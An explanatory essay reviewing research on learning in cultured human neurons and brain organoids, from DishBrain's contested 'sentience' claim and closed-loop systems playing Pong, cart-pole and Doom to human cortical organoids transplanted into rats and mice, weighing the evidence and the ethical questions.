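The best defence of the team is that scientists often give everyday words technical meanings, and careful readers can look up the definition. Friston's use of "surprise", for example, doesn't imply that bacteria are startled. The team defined "sentience" in the paper's introduction. Kagan had also drawn the distinction in print more than six months earlier, so the team didn't invent it in response to the critics.

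But people use the word "sentience", unlike "surprise", to decide which animals deserve protection. Someone who misunderstands it may think that a laboratory has made a creature that can suffer, which is a more serious mistake than getting a theory wrong by misunderstanding "surprise". Many people will read only the paper's title, which doesn't include the definition, so a glossary inside the paper would not help them.

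In the technical sense, "exhibit sentience" also adds nothing to "learn", which is already in the title. Nor does it describe a new result, since cultured neurons had responded to stimulation, and changed their responses, in experiments more than twenty years earlier. The experiment doesn't support a stronger meaning, so the critics have the better case on the choice of word.

Cortical Labs' publicity makes the charge of overselling more plausible. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues say they took care not to oversell the research and briefed experienced science reporters. But in a 2021 post, the company wrote of its work that "we don't know what we're making" and described the result as "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind".

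Even if researchers agreed on what "sentience" means, they would still disagree about whether the cultures showed intelligence. Kagan and colleagues think the cultures' activity was goal-directed, which is an empirical claim that a definition cannot settle.

The dispute is also about how widely to apply psychological terms. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, side with Kagan and cite the letter by Balci and colleagues as an example of gatekeeping. They complain that scientists call a change in an animal's behaviour "learning" but call a quantitatively indistinguishable change in a slime mould "adaptation". This is a good argument about learning, which researchers can define by what a system does and then measure. It works less well for sentience, which Rouleau and Levin define as the capacity for subjective experience and say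 nobody can measure directly. Kagan and colleagues say they do not mean "sentience" in that sense, so Rouleau and Levin support them while defining the word differently.

### Could the noise be bad for the culture?

The cultures might be sentient in the ordinary sense, even though Kagan and colleagues never claimed they were. If so, the four seconds of random pulses after each miss might be unpleasant for them. The team writes that a culture should act to "avoid" unpredictable input, and in everyday use "avoid" suggests dislike.

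Three things usually occur together in animals: a signal changes what the animal does later, the animal tends to leave or avoid a certain state, and that state feels unpleasant. A dog that touches a hot stove pulls its paw away, avoids the stove afterwards and feels pain. But a system may have the first or second of these features without the pain.

The noise probably was a signal that changed the cultures' behaviour. The team chose a voltage that it expected to make neurons fire whatever state they were in, and kept the ordinary sensory pulses too weak to do this. Cultures that received noise for misses and regular pulses for hits improved more than those that received neither. A yoked control would show whether the link between misses and noise mattered or whether the stimulation alone explained the improvement.

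It would take more evidence to show that cultures tend to stay out of noisy states. In DishBrain, the noise ended after four seconds whatever the culture did, so a culture could learn to miss the ball less often but not to escape the noise once it began. In a more direct test, activity in one region would bring noise, activity in another would bring regular pulses of the same strength and number, and the experimenters would swap the regions' roles from time to time. If activity kept shifting towards whichever region brought the regular pulses, this would be good evidence that the culture tends to avoid noise.

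If a culture learned to avoid noise, that would not be good evidence that noise feels bad to it. Sand on a vibrating metal plate gathers along the lines where the plate is still, because the vibration keeps throwing the grains around until they land there. Noise could similarly keep changing the culture's connections until they settle into a pattern that makes noise rare, whether or not noise feels like anything. Kagan and colleagues write that "there must be a motivation" for learning, but a culture could learn in this way without one.

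Nervous tissue in an animal can also learn to avoid a shock without any apparent feeling. After experimenters cut a rat's spinal cord, the part below the cut can learn to hold a leg up when lowering it brings a shock. The signals do not reach the brain, and hardly anyone thinks the severed cord is in pain.

To infer an unpleasant feeling in animals, researchers look for behaviour more flexible than simple avoidance, such as putting up with a harmful stimulus for a large enough reward, guarding or tending a wound, or seeking out a painkiller only when injured. A culture has no wound to tend, but a laboratory could adapt the other tests. It could check whether the culture accepts more noise in return for another stimulus that it reliably works to obtain, if one exists. It could also add a drug that makes pain less unpleasant for people without stopping them from detecting it. If the drug weakened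 the culture's avoidance but left its immediate response to each pulse unchanged, that would be more suggestive of an unpleasant feeling than avoidance alone.

Even then, the results would be weaker evidence of sentience than the same results in an animal. A simple program can weigh penalties against rewards, and a drug may change how neurons learn without relieving any distress. The case would be much stronger if the culture also contained circuits like those that make pain unpleasant in animals. DishBrain's culture of cortical cells had no pain receptors and none of the deeper brain structures that cortex normally works with.

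The noise also doesn't seem to have injured the cells. In pilot tests, cultures survived pulses of up to 3,000 millivolts for as long as an hour, with no significant change in their spontaneous activity afterwards. The noise in the game was 150 millivolts. This doesn't rule out an unpleasant feeling, which can occur without injury, but it removes one reason to compare the noise with a burn.

### An argument from the team's own theory

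Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, argue that the DishBrain team has its own reasons to worry about suffering. To avoid imposing their own theory of consciousness, they start from the free energy principle, which the team already accepts, and add a theory of consciousness built on it. On that theory, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant to a creature and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If this applied to DishBrain, missing the ball might feel bad and hitting it might feel good.

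They then cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks suffering requires four things. The system must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own. It must be in a state that feels bad because something has thwarted its preferences. And it must be unable to distance itself from that state by recognising it as a mere representation.

Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain meets the first condition, because it has only about a million neurons. They find it "not... entirely unreasonable" to consider whether it has a rudimentary self-model, since such models seem to have helped animals adapt to changing environments and DishBrain also adapts. They take the third condition to follow from the theory, and see no reason to think that human neurons would enable the system to distance itself. They conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence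 of suffering but is compatible with it, and that more complex successors might well be conscious.

The argument has some force against Friston, who has written about this theory of consciousness with its main proponent, Mark Solms, but less against the rest of the team. Someone can use the free energy principle to predict how neurons learn without accepting any theory of how feelings arise, and Milford and colleagues acknowledge that Friston did not develop the principle as a theory of consciousness.

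Milford and colleagues also apply Solms's theory too broadly. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms ties consciousness to homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal condition, and to the brainstem nuclei that carry it out. On this account, the uncertainty that feels bad is about the creature's bodily needs. DishBrain has no brainstem, an incubator controls its temperature, and missing the ball doesn't affect its supply of nutrients. Taken as a whole, the theory gives much less reason to worry about noise after a miss than they suggest.

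Their point about the self-model is also weak. Even if animals evolved self-models because these helped them adapt, many things, including bacteria, adapt without one.

Milford and colleagues also conflate the two senses of sentience when they discuss the Warnock Committee, whose work led Britain to limit research on human embryos to the first 14 days. They say the committee relied on three considerations: human origin, the potential to feel pain and the potential to become a human individual. They suggest that DishBrain arguably satisfies the first two, and support the second by noting that it receives stimuli and responds appropriately, but this shows only that it is responsive. Human origin is not evidence of feeling either, since a human skin cell has it too.

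Their recommendations are more moderate than their argument might suggest. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far, but work like DishBrain should be "strictly curtailed" until there is some agreement about consciousness and how to measure it. They would limit the number and types of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of experiments. These limits make more sense for large future systems than for DishBrain, which they doubt is conscious mainly because it is so small.

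### Kagan's later work on terms and measures

Kagan and colleagues had argued against early precautions in their 2022 commentary. They said flat cultures are closest in complexity to Hydrozoa, simple animals related to jellyfish, which few people consider conscious. They compared even the most complex organoids to arthropods, such as insects, which receive little legal protection in most countries. If organoids can replace some animals in research, restricting organoid use could also leave more animals in laboratories.

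The point about replacing animals is important, because mice are much more likely to suffer than a flat culture. The comparison with arthropods is less reassuring than intended, because many researchers now think crabs and insects may feel pain, and their lack of legal protection is no evidence that they don't. The commentary also calls organoids "a sustainable research model that does not experience suffering", but argues elsewhere that researchers need better ways to find out whether organoids are conscious.

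Kagan and colleagues make a good case against using hospital tests of consciousness on cultures without changing them. They say that the perturbational complexity index, which uses magnetic pulses, would show only connectivity in a culture. They compare it to disturbing an ants' nest. The ants' movements might become more complex by the same mathematical measure, but this would not show that the nest was conscious.

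Kagan later worked with the bioethicists J. Lomax Boyd and Julian Savulescu on a way to check such measures. In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (2024), Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues write mainly of "morally relevant states", using phenomenal consciousness as their example. They propose testing possible markers of consciousness in increasingly complex systems, from cultures to animals and people, and call this "experimental neuroethics".

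Kagan and colleagues give the example of neural criticality, a pattern of activity balanced between order and disorder. Some researchers have proposed it as an index of consciousness in patients. But flat cultures also come close to it, especially while playing a game, so the group concludes that criticality alone cannot be a marker of consciousness.

This conclusion assumes that the cultures are not conscious. Someone who considered criticality a reliable marker could conclude from the same result that they are. The assumption is reasonable for a thin layer of cortical cells, but it becomes less safe as the systems grow, which is when people will most need the test. The method is better at ruling out poor markers than at establishing good ones, because a marker that appeared in people but never in cultures might indicate consciousness or only some other feature of a human brain.

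People who work for Cortical Labs have helped to write much of this literature. In the DishBrain paper, Kagan declared that he was an employee and shareholder of the company, and Andy Kitchen, who designed the experiment with him, declared that he held shares. Both had an interest in related patents. Two other members of the team had received funding from the company. Two employees helped to write the 2022 commentary, and two helped to write the 2024 paper. On the other side of the dispute, the two people who wrote the letter by Balci and colleagues declared no related patents or interests, but nobody asked the other 28 signatories whether they had any.

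The Philosophy News essay notes that a cynic could suspect the company of calling its cultures "sentient" to attract attention and denying that they are conscious to avoid restrictions. Such motives don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a good reason for laboratories with no stake in the company to test whether its cultures merely respond to noise, tend to avoid it or find it unpleasant.

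## Later closed-loop systems, from pole balancing to Doom

DishBrain's programmers decided how the ball's position became pulses and how spikes became paddle movements, and they largely left both rules alone while the cultures played. Newer systems put more software between the tissue and the task, and some of that software learns too. This makes it harder to say how much of a performance belongs to the neurons. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, offer a notation that helps:

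y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the state of the game. The encoder e turns it into stimulation, the biological tissue b responds with spikes, and the decoder d turns the spikes into an action y. If the actions improve by more than luck would explain, e, b or d must have changed.

### Organoids that balance a pole

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained cortical organoids grown from mouse stem cells on cart-pole, a standard test for control systems. The controller has to push a virtual cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, and the team published the work in *Cell Reports* in 2026.

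The team began by recording each organoid's spontaneous activity to find up to 32 sites where a neuron seemed to be firing. It then stimulated each site 50 times and calculated how often a pulse at site i led to a spike at site j within ten milliseconds:

C(i, j) = (pulses at i followed by a spike at j) / 50

The experimenters used these figures to choose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring strongly connected pairs. If the organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first cycle of attempts, they chose different neurons.

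The pole's angle from vertical, θ, sets the number of pulses per second that each input neuron receives:

f₁ = [7(0.15 − sin θ)]²,  f₂ = [7(0.15 + sin θ)]²

When the pole is upright, each input receives about 1.1 pulses per second. At 16 degrees, where the attempt ends, one receives 8.9 and the other 0.8. (The preprint prints the 7 outside the square, which does not produce these rates.) Several times a second, the software compares the recent firing rates of the two output neurons and pushes the cart left or right with a force that depends on the difference.

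The organoid gets no training signal while the pole is up. When the pole falls, the software compares the average time balanced over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If the recent average is lower, it may send a 300-millisecond burst of pulses to neurons other than the inputs and outputs. The team tested three conditions: no training pulses, pulses to five neurons chosen at random, and "adaptive" pulses to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a value V for each candidate neuron and updates it after each attempt:

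V ← V + 0.3 (R − V) E

R is how long the organoid kept the pole up, and E is larger for neurons that the algorithm has stimulated recently. The algorithm chooses neurons with high values more often, so it tends to repeat stimulation that came before long attempts.

Attempts came in cycles of about 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between cycles. The team called a cycle proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of performances by a simulated random controller.

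| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) compares a success rate of 4.5% for random training with 46% for adaptive training. This exaggerates the advantage of adaptive training, because the 46% comes from experiments that used it throughout, and the preprint reports none that used random training throughout. The fairer comparison is 22.8% with 4.4%, still a large difference. The team did not test randomly chosen pairs of neurons, so some of the difference may come from stimulating two neurons rather than five. The team also treated cycles as independent in its statistics, though all 432 came from 16 organoids according to the preprint, or 19 according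 to the data that Robbins (2025) released.

During an attempt, the encoder and decoder are fixed and the pushes depend on how the neurons respond, so any improvement within a cycle must come from a change in the tissue. But the algorithm searched for the pulses that worked, and it kept its estimates of their value over whole experiments, whereas the organoids' performance fell back to baseline during the 45-minute rest. A later cycle could therefore pair an organoid that had lost its training with an algorithm that already had good estimates of which pulses work.

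The choice of neurons also mattered. The strength of the direct connections explained about 45% of the variation in the best performance across experiments, so part of the success came from finding a pathway that already suited the task. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, said the organoids had no body to sustain and "no goals to pursue". That seems right, despite the paper's title, because the only explicit goal was in the software that compared one set of attempts with another.

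### How neurons came to play Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game, on the CL1. The character wandered along corridors, shot at enemies and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons* reports that an independent programmer, Sean Cole, built the system in about a week. The code is public, so anyone can trace each step from the game to the neurons and back.

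The software starts with the screen image and with facts that a human player would have to judge by eye, such as the distance to the walls in twelve directions. An artificial neural network, the encoder, converts these into stimulation by choosing the electrodes and the frequency, strength and number of pulses. The software counts the spikes that the neurons fire in response, and a decoder converts the counts into moves. DOOM Neuron, the project's documentation, lists the moves as walking forwards or backwards, sidestepping, turning and attacking. Killing enemies, picking up armour and surviving earn rewards, which train the software and also determine which feedback pulses the neurons receive.

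The company's own account makes the encoder sound simpler. Its chief technology officer explains in the video that a demon on the left of the screen leads to stimulation on the left of the sensory area, Smithsonian Magazine reports. In Cole's *doom-neuron* code, however, the encoder is a network that learns which stimulation earns rewards. Programmers usually train a network by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would alter the result, but nobody can do that calculation through living cells. The encoder instead varies its stimulation at random, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts its weights. In its basic form, the adjustment is proportional to

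A ∇ log p(u | s)

Here p(u | s) is the probability of choosing stimulation u when the game is in state s, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A measures how much better the results were than expected. The update makes a stimulation more likely if the results that followed were better than expected, and less likely if they were worse.

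This procedure rewards any stimulation that leads to good play, whether it helps the neurons learn or just makes them fire in the pattern that the decoder translates into "attack". In the second case, the encoder determines the actions and the neurons only relay them.

The decoder can learn too, since its weights are trainable by default. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, warns that the software may be bypassing the neurons, and quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts to choose the actions itself. But Cole wrote this about an optional, more complex decoder, and used a simpler one for the video. The simpler decoder scores each action by a weighted sum of spike counts and adds nothing else, so it can't play well unless the spikes carry information about the game. Most of the skill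 is therefore probably not in the decoder, though it could still be in the encoder.

### Controls that separate the neurons from the software

Cole tested the neurons' contribution by replacing their spikes with zeros and with random numbers. He reports that the system then learned nothing, but gives no figures. When every spike count is zero, every weighted sum is zero, so nothing in the game can influence the choice of action. Random spikes carry no information about the game. Even if the result is correct, it therefore shows only that information has to pass through the dish. A row of wires from the stimulating electrodes to the recording ones would produce the same result.

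Silent tissue is a more demanding control if the experimenter keeps the real dish and stops the neurons from firing, for instance with tetrodotoxin. The pulses can still reach the recording electrodes through the liquid, but any skill that remains doesn't come from spikes. A dish with medium and no cells serves a similar purpose. Such controls are necessary because, as Robbins and colleagues point out, other researchers found that even a hydrogel, a soft material with no cells, improved at Pong when they connected it to the game through electrodes.

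Another control is to shuffle the spikes, keeping their total number but assigning them to different electrodes or times. If the system plays just as well, the decoder was using only the overall level of activity. If it plays worse, the pattern matters, though the neurons may have produced the same pattern before training.

To find out whether the neurons learn from the consequences of their activity, an experimenter has to freeze the encoder and decoder together and add a yoked control. Cole comes closest, reporting that rewards kept rising after he froze the encoder, but he doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder, and he shows no data. According to the project's documentation, this test proves the neurons are learning, but that claim is too strong.

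Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone. This suggests that the neurons contributed something, though not necessarily learning. In reservoir computing, researchers feed signals into a physical system with complicated dynamics, leave the system unchanged, and train only a readout of its responses. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Silicon* that even a bucket of water can act as the reservoir. A culture could help in the same way, by mixing present and past inputs into patterns that are easier for the decoder to use.

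Zhou and colleagues, of Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, ran a much better test. Their cultures steered an agent around a six-by-six grid to find food. A signal indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. The encoder, decoder and feedback rule stayed fixed during each trial. With the best settings, the cultures scored 5.6 times as much over five short episodes as a control that replayed recorded spontaneous activity. The match between the signal and the chosen action improved from episode to episode. This match hardly changed in dishes without cells, or when the team scrambled which region controlled which action.

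This is good evidence that the tissue itself changed in a useful way, but the way the team selected the settings weakens it. The team screened 1,296 combinations of settings in the first stage and later measured the trend in the best and worst 1% of those it had kept. Each group will tend to include some settings where the match rose or fell by luck. The match fell in the worst group, which the team interprets as the cultures adapting in an unhelpful direction. Selecting the extremes could produce the same pattern, so the controls need to go through the same selection. However, the team also tried its shortlisted settings on different cultures and again found learning, which luck alone would not explain.

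### The same culture with different codes

The effect of an interface is clearest when the cells stay the same. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used one CL1 culture to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each stimulating electrode. They trained a decoder on the culture's responses, held it fixed, and then began giving the culture feedback on whether each answer was right.

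The best accuracy with feedback was 51.0%, about the same as guessing, when a pixel's brightness determined how soon its pulse arrived. It was 62.8% when brightness determined the pulse rate, and 95.6% when brightness determined the spacing of pulses within short bursts.

The comparison is biased towards bursts, because the group ran 55 sessions with bursts and only one with the first method, and the best of 55 sessions will usually beat a single session. The number of sessions is less likely to explain the effect of electrode choice. Four sessions with well-chosen electrodes and concentrated feedback reached 95.6%, while 39 sessions with drifting electrodes and more widely spread feedback reached only 83.3%, despite many more chances for a high score.

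The best setup had already scored 91.9% before the culture received any feedback. It gained only 3.7 percentage points afterwards, and every other encoding scored worse with feedback than without it. So most of the final score comes from the culture responding differently to two stimuli and a trained decoder detecting the difference, and has little to do with learning from success and failure. When the group added two more digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%, about twice the level of guessing.

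### Are neurons faster learners than algorithms?

Researchers at Cortical Labs often argue that neurons are sample-efficient, meaning they need little practice to improve. The main evidence is a comparison of Pong-playing cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, an earlier version of that work, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) tried to make the comparison fairer by varying the algorithms' input. The algorithms received a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, or the position of the ball alone. With all three inputs, the cultures had longer average rallies than the algorithms in the last fifteen minutes. But with only the ball's position, one algorithm, A2C, had a higher share of long rallies than the human cultures.

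The cultures and the algorithms played about the same number of rallies, but that does not mean they had equal practice, because a rally lasts until the player misses and a better player therefore gets more practice from each one. A culture's synapses can also change throughout a rally, whereas an algorithm learns only when its programmer has scheduled an update.

An algorithm also doesn't have to play in real time. A computer can play a great many rallies of simple Pong in twenty minutes, and a test of which learner improves faster by the clock should let it. A test of learning from scarce experience has a better reason to limit the number of rallies, but it should then count what prepared each learner before the game. DishBrain's team had used pilot games to find a layout of the motor regions that raised the cultures' scores, and the neurons' learning mechanisms had evolved over hundreds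 of millions of years. The algorithms had designers too, but their networks started the game with no useful connections.

The choice of algorithm to compare with cultures also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that their cultures beat an optimised deep reinforcement learning algorithm by 18% in one version of the food task and 25% in another, after 150 moves in each. But the signal in that task has three values and the agent has three possible actions, so a much simpler program could learn which action works best for each signal by keeping a table of nine numbers. The team excluded such methods because they don't capture the complexity of learning in neural networks. That is a reason to study deep networks, but outperforming one doesn't show that neurons learn unusually quickly. Comparing cultures, deep networks and simple programs after ten, a hundred and ten thousand attempts would be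 more informative.

### Networks of three organoids

Researchers can also give tissue a new ability by changing the tissue rather than its interface. In 2026 Chow, Ikeuchi and colleagues reported that networks of three organoids came to respond differently to two inputs after open-loop training, whereas single organoids and networks of two did not.

Like the cortical slices that learned the timing of flashes, this result counts against treating learning as evidence that tissue has a sensorimotor loop. It also suggests that a larger network can do something new without any change in its coupling to the world. Ranking organoids by coupling alone would put all three kinds of network at the same level.

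Open-loop success doesn't always involve learning, though. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes using organoids' responses to classify Braille patterns, but presents the experiment as a test of encoding and decoding rather than of organoid learning. To show that tissue has learned, an experimenter has to find a change in its response to the same stimulus, not just a program that can interpret the response.

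### Better scores from an unchanged simulation

Simulated fragments make the problem of credit especially clear. If a programmer connected the simulated patch of cortex, with its fixed synapses, to Doom through an encoder and a decoder like Cole's, the character might move sensibly and shoot accurately after enough training. The patch would fire differently because it would be receiving different input. But its synapses and the rule that governs its neurons would be the same, so all the learning would have happened outside the patch.

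If the patch's synapses could change, the programmer could still find out whether the skill was in the patch, the software or both. The programmer could save the patch and the software before and after training, then test each version of the patch with each version of the software. If the old patch played as well as the new one when paired with the new software, the changes in the patch contributed nothing to the improvement. If only the new patch and new software played well together, each would have adapted to the other, and it would make little sense to credit the improvement to either one alone. Nobody can run this test on a living culture, because it can't be copied.

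Anyone who thinks concern for a fragment's welfare should begin when it can pursue a goal competently would need to explain how training two other networks could make the patch itself matter more. A fragment's failure at a task is also weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A culture that scores 51% with one code and 95.6% with another is no less capable when the experimenter picks the worse code.

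### Closed-loop tissue for sale

DishBrain needed a laboratory that could grow neurons, build the equipment and write the software. A CL1 costs about $35,000 and keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, and customers can also rent time on cultures in Melbourne over the internet. The group that compared encodings worked at a university in Dresden. Schottlender and colleagues note in their survey of the field that many scientific teams cannot keep neurons alive themselves, and remote access removes that obstacle. The Santa Cruz team gives away BrainDance, its software for running such experiments, so that biologists can train organoids without writing a game or a hardware interface.

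As a result, the person who decides how to stimulate the tissue may be a programmer who has never seen it. According to Cole's notes, the feedback settings for particular events in Doom were chosen arbitrarily. That is normal in a hobby project, but these settings control how strongly living neurons are stimulated after the character is hurt. In the food task, an optimisation program, rather than a person, chose the individual settings sent to the cultures, which spent about 4,000 hours interacting with the game.

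Kagan told Scientific American that asking whether the neurons like Doom is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function. That may well be true of a flat culture, but the people who buy access will decide what to do with the next generation of tissue. David Haussler, a leader of the Santa Cruz work, said that replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. Free software makes it easier for others to attempt this kind of work.

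Some researchers are beginning to build oversight into their own work. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a $1.9 million project to develop benchmarks for organoid learning and use them to monitor for possible consciousness. If the benchmarks are task scores, researchers will have to run them with the software frozen and the neurons silenced. Otherwise, they could mistake a better encoder for a more capable organoid.

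## Human cortical tissue transplanted into rats and mice

Electrodes can give neurons in a dish an input and an output. An organoid transplanted into a living animal also gets blood, immune cells and a brainstem, and it joins a nervous system that has to keep a body alive. *An in vivo model of functional and vascularized human brain organoids* (2018) describes human organoids transplanted into the brains of adult mice. The grafts developed blood vessels and sent axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, into several regions of the host's brain.

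An adult brain has already formed most of its connections, which probably limits how well a graft can join its circuits. Sergiu Paşca's laboratory at Stanford therefore transplanted organoids into newborn animals, first rats and then mice.

### What a living brain did for the neurons

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, injected one- to two-month-old organoids into the part of the cortex that processes touch in rat pups aged three to seven days. The pups had an immune defect that kept them from rejecting human cells. In pups this young, fibres from the thalamus are still growing into the touch area, so the human neurons could compete for them.

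In the paper's original version, which *Nature* amended with an *Author Correction* (2026), scans after about two months showed a graft in 81% of the rats. The grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months, and the rats' blood vessels and microglia spread through them. About three quarters of the rats were alive after a year. The team found no problems with the rats' movement or memory, and their EEGs looked normal.

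To see what the host had contributed, the team compared neurons in the grafts with neurons of the same age from organoids that had stayed in a dish. At around eight months, the grafted neurons had cell bodies 1.5 times as wide, twice as many dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and six times the total dendrite length. They could also fire faster and received more signals through their synapses. The measurements of shape come from only eight neurons in dishes and six in grafts, but the differences are large. Electrically, the grafted neurons resembled neurons that surgeons had removed from the cortex of people after birth, although the neurons from people had more branches.

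The body seems to have let the neurons grow larger and better connected without speeding up their development much. Gene activity in both the grafts and the dish organoids most closely matched the late fetal period, though the grafts were somewhat further along. The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas* describes how human neurons in a rodent's brain develop at their own slow pace. This is consistent with the Harvard organoids, which aged at a human pace without a body.

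Revah and colleagues made organoids from the cells of three people with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder of brain development. The patients' neurons branched abnormally after transplantation but not in a dish. So an organoid in a dish that lacks some feature of a mature brain may still have cells that would develop that feature elsewhere.

It is much less clear which part of the body made the difference, because the host supplied blood, immune cells, growth signals and sensory input together. The studies of hemispherotomy have the same weakness. Raising some of the rats with their whiskers trimmed from birth would help. If their grafts matured just as well, touch would matter less than blood supply. The team trimmed the whiskers and kept the rats in the dark, but only for the week before it measured gene activity. Even then, genes that neurons switch on when they are active were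 expressed more strongly in the grafts than in the dish.

### Whiskers, water and a flash of blue light

The grafts also received signals from the rat's senses. The team used a modified virus that spreads backwards across synapses and found that rat neurons in the thalamus and cortex had connected to the human cells within two weeks of the transplant. Kataoka and colleagues suggested that a graft might be an island of awareness until it connects to its host, but in these rats some connections had already formed while the human tissue was still very immature.

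Some of the grafts contained a protein that makes neurons fire in blue light, so the researchers could confirm that a neuron they were recording was human. They then moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats. Across three rats, 13 of the identified human neurons (about 54%) fired more after a whisker moved. The response peaked after roughly 650 milliseconds, whereas neurons in a rat's own whisker cortex usually respond within tens of milliseconds. Signals from the whiskers were reaching the graft, but it was not processing touch as the rat's cortex does.

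Between whisker movements, the grafts fired in synchronised bursts of about half a second, separated by silences of about two seconds. Trujillo and colleagues showed that cortical organoids in a dish can produce similar bursts, so the grafts still had this immature pattern after several months in a working brain. Revah and colleagues don't know whether the pattern is a normal stage of development or results from the grafts' lack of inhibitory neurons.

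The result for vision is slightly stronger. Jgamadze, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Structural and functional integration of human forebrain organoids*, transplanted organoids into the injured visual cortex of adult rats. The human neurons responded to what the rats saw and became selective for particular visual features.

Revah and colleagues also tested whether a graft could influence behaviour. They implanted an optical fibre in the graft and shone blue or red light into it for five seconds at a time, in random order. Rats got water if they licked a spout during blue light, but not during red light. On the first day, the rats licked equally often under both colours. By the fifteenth day, eight of nine rats licked more during blue light. Nine control rats had grafts containing a fluorescent protein that doesn't make neurons fire, and none of them learned the difference. The successful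 rats must therefore have relied on the firing of human neurons and not on seeing the light.

Revah and colleagues conclude that activating the graft can "drive reward-seeking behaviour". The reward was water, and the thirsty rat learned that a certain signal in its brain meant water was available, much as it could have learned to respond to a buzzer. This doesn't show that the graft wanted anything or that its firing felt good. All the learning could have taken place in rat neurons, just as, when a culture of neurons plays Doom, all the learning could take place in the surrounding software.

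The experiment bears on Croxford and Bayne's doubt that anything in an isolated organoid uses its activity as a representation. After training, the rat, rather than the graft itself, used the graft's activity as a sign of water.

### Mice with a mostly human cortex

Even in newborn rats, the host's neurons developed ahead of the transplanted human ones. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than those of mice, Paşca says in NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), so by the time the human neurons have grown a few millimetres, the host's neurons have taken most of the available connections. In a study that *Nature* published in September 2026, Kaganovsky, Paşca and colleagues removed the competition from the host's neurons.

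They deleted a gene in mouse embryos so that most of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus never formed. The resulting "apallial" mice had about half the normal brain volume, though their brainstem and other deep structures remained. Soon after birth, some received four human cortical organoids each, and the team calls these mice xenocortical. Each organoid contained about 100,000 neurons, and within a few months there were roughly four million in total, according to Cottier, in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*. That is far fewer than the roughly 14 million missing mouse neurons. The 91.9% figure in EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* comes from seven mice at three months.

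The grafts developed blood vessels and sent fibres as far as the spinal cord. They also contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, which are long, thin cells that are rare in the brain and hard to grow in dishes. The 2022 rats didn't have these cells. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*, asked Paşca what made the difference. Paşca doesn't know yet, but suggests that such neurons may need distant targets to connect to, or that the living brain provides growth factors, activity or a blood supply that a dish lacks.

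The graft was large but immature. After about six months it had no proper layers and was roughly as developed as a fetal human cortex halfway through pregnancy. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher at the Technical University of Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the study documents well that human and mouse neurons grew connections to each other, but does not show that the graft performs a function in the mouse's brain. Its network activity was still that of developing tissue.

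### How the mice behaved

The team compared xenocortical mice with ordinary mice and with apallial mice that had no graft. The apallial mice moved surprisingly well, and Paşca told NPR that nobody could tell by looking at them that half of the brain was missing, but they did badly on memory tasks. The xenocortical mice did better at these tasks and at interacting with other mice. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) reports that they fell between the other two groups in an analysis of spontaneous behaviour.

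The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which supports research on animals, gives a simpler account in *Human tissue grows in mouse brains*. It says the xenocortical mice performed similarly to healthy ones, with no sign that human tissue had made them more intelligent. The second point seems right, but the first leaves out the differences in coordination and spontaneous behaviour.

*Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (movetheneedle.news, 2026) points out that the researchers have not established which behaviours, if any, require the transplanted cells. The human neurons may have taken over the work of the missing cortex, but a graft could also help in other ways, for instance by releasing growth factors that support the mouse's own neurons. The team could test this by temporarily switching the human neurons off. If a mouse's memory got worse while they were off and recovered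 afterwards, their activity was probably contributing.

An oxygen-deprivation experiment gives some indirect evidence that the graft affects behaviour. After a period of low oxygen, the human tissue showed a strong injury response and the mice carrying it had trouble walking, while mice without grafts did not. But injured tissue can disturb the surrounding brain even if it had no useful function before the injury.

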